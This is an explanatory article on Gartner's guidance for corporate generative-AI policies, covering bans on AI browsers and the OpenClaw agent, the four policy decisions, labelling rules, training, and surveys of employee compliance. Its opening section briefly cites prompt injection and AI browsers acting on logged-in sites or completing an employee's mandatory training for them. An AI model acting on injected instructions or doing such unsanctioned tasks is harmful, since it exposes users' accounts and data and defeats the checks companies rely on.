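In December 2025, Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. An AI browser, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, has a built-in model that can read web pages and carry out tasks on them for the user.

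Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* listed the analysts' reasons, which included prompt injection, stolen credentials and sensitive data lost to cloud services. An AI browser might also book the wrong flight or complete an employee's mandatory security training for them. Critics argued much as Gartner had in 2023. Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 told the magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable, and Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called this one a "futile attempt" to police technology that had already spread throughout companies.

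Gartner's two positions can be reconciled because chatbots and AI browsers pose different risks. The main risk with a chatbot is what employees type into it, which they can do on any phone. An AI browser can act on sites where the employee is logged in, and much of its risk comes from that. Keeping AI browsers off work computers removes much of that risk even if employees use them at home, provided they can't log in to company systems from there. The block has to work on the computer itself as well as on the network. Palo Alto Networks' *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control*, which promotes a Gartner research note, recommends stricter control over what can run on work devices. The company is a security vendor, so it has an interest in that advice.

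In early 2026 Gartner took an equally hard line on OpenClaw, an AI agent that takes instructions through messaging apps and can manage files and run commands on a computer. Gartner called its security risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings* summarised the advice to administrators as "snuff it out", and reported that several cloud companies already offered the agent as a service.

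By May, Gartner was also offering a Chinese-language webinar, *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), to teach companies how to use OpenClaw safely. Gartner said it did so because employees increasingly wanted the tool.

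## Writing and running the employee policy

A company that allows ChatGPT in any form has to tell staff what they may do with it. Gartner divided this work into four decisions: how much risk to accept, what to restrict, who decides, and what to disclose. Laura Cohn presented them in the November 2023 release, but the earlier article in Gartner's magazine, in the issue *AI Here and Now* (2023), also includes a table of permitted and prohibited uses and a list of instructions for staff, both missing from the release.

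### Risk tolerance

Gartner advised general counsel to begin by discussing "must-avoid outcomes" with senior management. It defined these as severe but avoidable events that would prevent a company from achieving its strategic goals. The general counsel lists the possible uses of generative AI in the business, considers what each might cause, and separates the must-avoid outcomes from risks worth taking for the benefit.

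Gartner gave the example of a consumer products company. If its AI application gave customers legally, financially or morally unsound advice, they might lose trust in the brand, which could be a must-avoid outcome. The company might accept its chatbot suggesting a harmless but poor way to use a product.

This is a sensible place to start, because executives can say what would ruin the company without knowing how a language model works. But few mistakes by individual employees would meet the definition. The $2,500 sanction in the Delaware case did not stop a law firm from reaching its strategic goals, and one customer list pasted into ChatGPT probably wouldn't stop a retailer. Both would still want rules against such mistakes, so most of the policy has to come from the second decision.

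### Use cases and restrictions

For the second decision, the GC asks departments such as marketing, sales and customer service how they use GenAI or plan to use it, and how soon. The GC then ranks the uses by the likelihood and severity of harm. Gartner thought human review might be enough for low-risk uses, such as finding ideas for a staff outing. It suggested requiring approval from a manager or an AI committee for higher-risk uses, such as writing content for customers, and possibly banning the riskiest.

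In the magazine, Gartner sorted some examples of AI use into three categories. Brainstorming, translation and trusted software within the company's security perimeter are "approved". Buying new software, or using algorithms in HR or another department, "requires approval". Entering company secrets, client data or personal details into AI platforms that don't protect them is "prohibited". Gartner suggested notifying a manager or HR of approved uses, notifying legal or procurement of uses that need approval, and reporting prohibited uses through the misconduct procedure. A company that copies this should decide whether staff really need to notify a manager before they brainstorm with AI, since few will do so.

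The instructions for staff were short:

- Don't enter personally identifiable information.
- Don't enter sensitive information.
- Don't enter the company's intellectual property without checking with the team that reviews AI use, such as security.
- Turn off chat history in external tools that allow it.
- Check output closely for factual errors and for biased or inappropriate statements.

By December, according to Gartner, Stuart Strome was telling legal leaders to adopt a firmer rule that prohibited staff from entering any intellectual property into public tools. This rule is probably easier to follow, because an employee with a deadline may not wait for the security team to reply.

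Gartner recommended stricter rules for public tools than for those from a trusted supplier such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, though staff should check the output of any tool for hallucinations and bias.

Gartner's model for human review was the City of Boston's *Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (Garces, 2023), which the city's chief information officer published on 18 May 2023, the same day as Gartner's six risks. Garces told staff to verify output by researching its claims independently, and to consult someone proficient in the language before using text they couldn't understand. Gartner left out the language rule, although its low-risk examples included translation, which a reviewer can't check without being able to read the original.

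### Three tasks put through the scheme

The table below is an illustration. It applies Gartner's scheme to three tasks that an employee might want to do with a public chatbot.

| Task | Category | Control | Approver | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a published foreign regulation | Approved | Someone who reads the language checks the translation | None | Label it as a machine translation and name the tool |
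| Draft an email to a customer | Requires approval | No customer data in the prompt; the sender checks every statement | Manager or AI committee | Tell the customer that the company used AI |
| Translate a confidential client contract | Prohibited | Use a human translator, or a licensed tool cleared for client data | Nobody | None, because there should be no output |

A policy has to sort uses by data and tool as well as by task. Gartner's categories put translation under "approved", so an employee might paste in a contract that contains a client's secrets as readily as a regulation that is already public. Translating the contract could move to "requires approval" if the company had a licensed tool whose supplier had agreed to protect client data.

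Boston has since reorganised its own rules in this way. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI) Policy*, rewritten in January 2025 and amended in March 2026, lets staff use any kind of data in tools the city developed, and data of medium or low sensitivity in outside tools the city has approved. Staff may not use other tools for city work. The policy bans some tasks with any tool, including evaluating job candidates and deciding who is eligible for benefits. Staff may not use these tools to translate "Vital Documents", a category defined in the city code, without consent from the city's language access team. Translating even a public document can be too risky if residents depend on it.

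Gartner distinguished between assessing a new use and reviewing the output of an approved one. For the customer email, "approval" could mean that a manager approves the use once or approves every message. It makes more sense for the manager to approve the use once and for the sender to check each email.

Employees may also misjudge which category a task belongs in. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed freelancers and the clients who hire them. The freelancers consistently considered drafting emails a minor use of AI, but clients considered it major if the email went to a customer or an employer. The researchers then showed 100 other freelancers policies that clients had written. They consistently misread how much AI use the policies allowed, especially when a policy permitted AI for only some tasks. Employees may do better because, unlike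 freelancers, they can ask a compliance department, but "minor tasks only" is still a poor rule. Following Gartner's advice to include specific examples of acceptable uses in the policy would avoid some of this confusion.

### Decision rights and ownership

For the third decision, Gartner wanted companies to settle decision rights, meaning who approves new AI uses and exceptions, who assesses risks, who monitors staff, who disciplines them and who answers questions. The policy should identify uses that need no approval. For the rest, it should name the role that can approve them and give that role's contact details.

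Gartner left open which department should own the policy. Its suggested points of contact were legal, information security, IT and a company AI committee, which might include the chief executive. The list omits HR, but in a June 2023 survey that Gartner (2023) published in July, 35% of 133 HR leaders expected to lead their organisation's approach to AI ethics. Of the 167 respondents to another question, 58% said they were working with IT to explore uses for GenAI, and 45% said they were doing so with legal and compliance. These figures do not show how many HR departments were writing a policy with the lawyers.

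In December, Strome recommended creating a cross-functional steering committee, or widening the mandate of an existing one, to set standards and agree on responsibilities. The committee can settle disagreements between departments, but employees still need one person to go to with questions.

Companies have still not settled who is responsible for AI. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. Asked who was ultimately responsible for AI, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. ISACA, an association for these professions, sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits from evidence of confusion. But its respondents should be better informed about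 this than most employees.

### Disclosure and the labelling rule

The last decision is what to disclose about the company's use of AI. Gartner recommended telling people inside and outside the company about its use of GenAI and any monitoring of that use. It again cited Boston as an example. Garces had asked staff to disclose even minimal use and to name the model and version in a footer, with sample credit lines such as "This text was summarized using Google Bard". Gartner wrote that the city "mandates" disclosure, which was a strong word for interim guidelines.

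Gartner changed the scope of the labelling rule twice in 2023. In the magazine, it wanted employees to label output as machine generated. In November, Cohn extended this to all "GenAI-influenced output". In December, Strome asked for a clear indication of GenAI's role only on public-facing output.

Cohn's November version is the hardest to follow now that AI is built into ordinary office software. Many people wouldn't think they were using GenAI when a word processor suggests the end of a sentence or an email program summarises a thread. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that one in five US employees were unsure in the second quarter of 2026 whether their organisation had integrated AI tools at all. If everyone did follow the rule, so many documents would carry the label that readers could not tell a memo AI had proofread from one it had written.

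Staff also have a reason not to disclose their AI use, because an employee who always labels it may look less competent than a colleague who uses AI just as much without saying so. Hwang and colleagues cite reviews showing that a label alone can change how credible people find identical content. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of knowledge workers, cites research in which people reported up to 40% less GenAI use for themselves than for others.

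Only 18% of ISACA's respondents said their organisation required staff to disclose substantial AI help with work products and enforced the rule. Another 20% reported a requirement without consistent enforcement, and 32% reported no requirement.

People can follow narrower rules. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) require staff always to cite AI-generated images, video and audio, but to cite other content only if AI generated all of it. An employee who rewrites one sentence of AI-generated text could therefore claim an exemption. Boston's current policy has no general labelling rule, though the city gives staff more detailed guidance separately. For most companies, limiting the rule to public-facing output, as Strome does, is probably the best starting point, with an exception for spelling and grammar checks. Where a law requires disclosure, the company has to follow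 the law's wording instead.

### Assessments, pop-ups and training

Gartner's June 2023 advice on AI regulation covers some of what a company needs alongside the policy. For transparency, Gartner suggested adding a section on AI to the company's online "Trust Center" or giving people a notice when collecting their data. It also suggested requiring suppliers to say when they plan to use AI. For risk management, it recommended algorithmic impact assessments, which document the decisions behind an AI system and help show that the company took care. For human oversight, it suggested appointing an AI point person to help technical teams design controls, and setting up an ethics board with outside experts. For privacy by design, it advised assessing privacy risks early in a project.

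These measures suit a hiring tool or a support bot better than an employee's request for a summary. Nobody will complete an impact assessment for every summary, so the policy should specify when one is needed. The "requires approval" category is an obvious trigger, since Gartner had already put algorithms in HR in that category.

In December, Strome suggested adding pop-ups to GenAI tools that require users to attest that they are not using them for a prohibited purpose. He also suggested that companies alert staff when the policy changes and adapt their existing data inventories to track GenAI. A pop-up reminds people of the rule when they need it and gives the company a record that they saw it. But people get used to clicking through such messages, and it would be hard for the company to add one to a public chatbot on an employee's phone.

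Training was not among the four decisions, although Strome later told companies to document who was responsible for it. *Generative AI for Organizational Use* (Ezzell, 2023), a checklist from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, has a separate section on training. It was published in July 2023 and drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Like Gartner, it recommends listing permitted and prohibited uses and naming a contact. It also recommends regular reminders and suggests that companies might have staff keep their prompts and chat transcripts. Boston now requires staff to complete training before they get access to the city's AI tools.

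### How Gartner revised the advice

In Gartner's *Three Tips for Compliance and Ethics Officers to Integrate AI* (September 2024), Lauren Kornutick, who co-wrote the magazine article, recommended fitting AI guidance into the existing structure of a company's code of conduct, the general statement of how it expects staff to behave. She also recommended giving practical examples for particular roles and not overstating the company's controls. The code should link to the detailed policy and agree with it.

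The warning about overstatement was new, and it applies to Gartner's own advice from the year before. A company that adopted "mandatory human review" in 2023 and published it in its code would be claiming that a person checks everything. If staff routinely sent AI-written text unread, that claim would be false, and the company would also be failing to enforce its controls. Kornutick advised compliance officers to confirm with IT, privacy and risk colleagues that people follow a process before mentioning it in the code.

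Strome revised the approval process in a March 2026 interview (Gartner, 2026). He recommended clear "go/no-go criteria" so that business teams know when a use needs additional legal review and lawyers can concentrate on high-risk uses. Companies could identify those uses by adding questions to their existing risk assessments. He also said that the legal department need not lead AI governance permanently. If another department already leads it, the lawyers can assess legal risks and check suppliers, and if nobody does, the general counsel should set up the structure and assign decision rights.

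This is a change of emphasis more than of principle, since Gartner had already exempted some low-risk uses from approval in 2023. It is still useful, because AI features now arrive in software that a company already owns. A legal department that reviewed every one would soon have a backlog, which would tempt employees to skip the review.

Strome also advised building the compliance framework on principles common to the jurisdictions where a company operates, so that a new law requires only minor changes. Cohn had looked for such principles in five jurisdictions in 2023. Shared principles make a good base for an employee policy, which has to be short. But the company still has to read the laws themselves, which can differ as much as California's and the EU's rules on bots do.

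### Whether employees know and follow the rules

In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38% of respondents said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% reported a limited policy and 25% reported none. Only 33% said their organisation trained all employees on AI.

Staff may not know their employer's AI policy. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, describes interviews at one software company between July and September 2026. Of 65 people asked about the AI policy, 41 were not aware of one, 18 were aware but unclear on the details, and six said they knew it and followed it. Of the 36 who used AI most often, 31 were unaware or unclear. The sample was not random, and Verì does not establish whether a policy existed, so some of the 41 may have been right that there was none. Interviewees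 also had no answer option for knowing the policy and ignoring it.

In a 2026 survey of 241 IT professionals, 35% had little or no confidence that colleagues who used AI knew the company's rules for it, and 12% were very confident, according to IT Brew's *More than one-third of IT pros aren't confident employees know AI policies*.

A policy may slightly improve employees' knowledge of how ChatGPT handles data. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) report a survey, apparently from early 2024, of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. It included 11 true-or-false questions on data handling, with "unsure" counted as wrong. Respondents got 36% right on average. Those whose employers had a GenAI policy did slightly better but still averaged under 40%. Overall, 90% wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise their personal information, a mistake that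 could easily lead someone to paste in a customer's details. Only 12 of the 103 people with a policy at work said it required training or similar preparation first.

People whose employer had a policy also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. Nirschl and colleagues conclude that policies encourage broader use, which would support Gartner's view that clear rules help staff experiment. But they surveyed each person only once, and employers whose staff already used ChatGPT for many tasks may have been more likely to write a policy.

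The largest survey on compliance is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and nearly half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, according to TechInformed. Tech Brew's *Workers are using AI faster than their employers can make rules* (2025) reports that half of workers in the United States had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, 44% had knowingly used it improperly, and 46% had uploaded sensitive information or intellectual property to public AI platforms. People tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the true figures may be higher.

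Some of these employees knew the rule and broke it, and others didn't know there was one. More training and better examples would help those who didn't know the rule, but those who broke it knowingly need an approved tool that is good enough to use, or controls that stop confidential data from leaving the company. Mike Toole of the security company Blumira told IT Brew that companies need such controls as well as a good policy and user education, because "you just can't ask people to do the right thing" when the rules are so complex.
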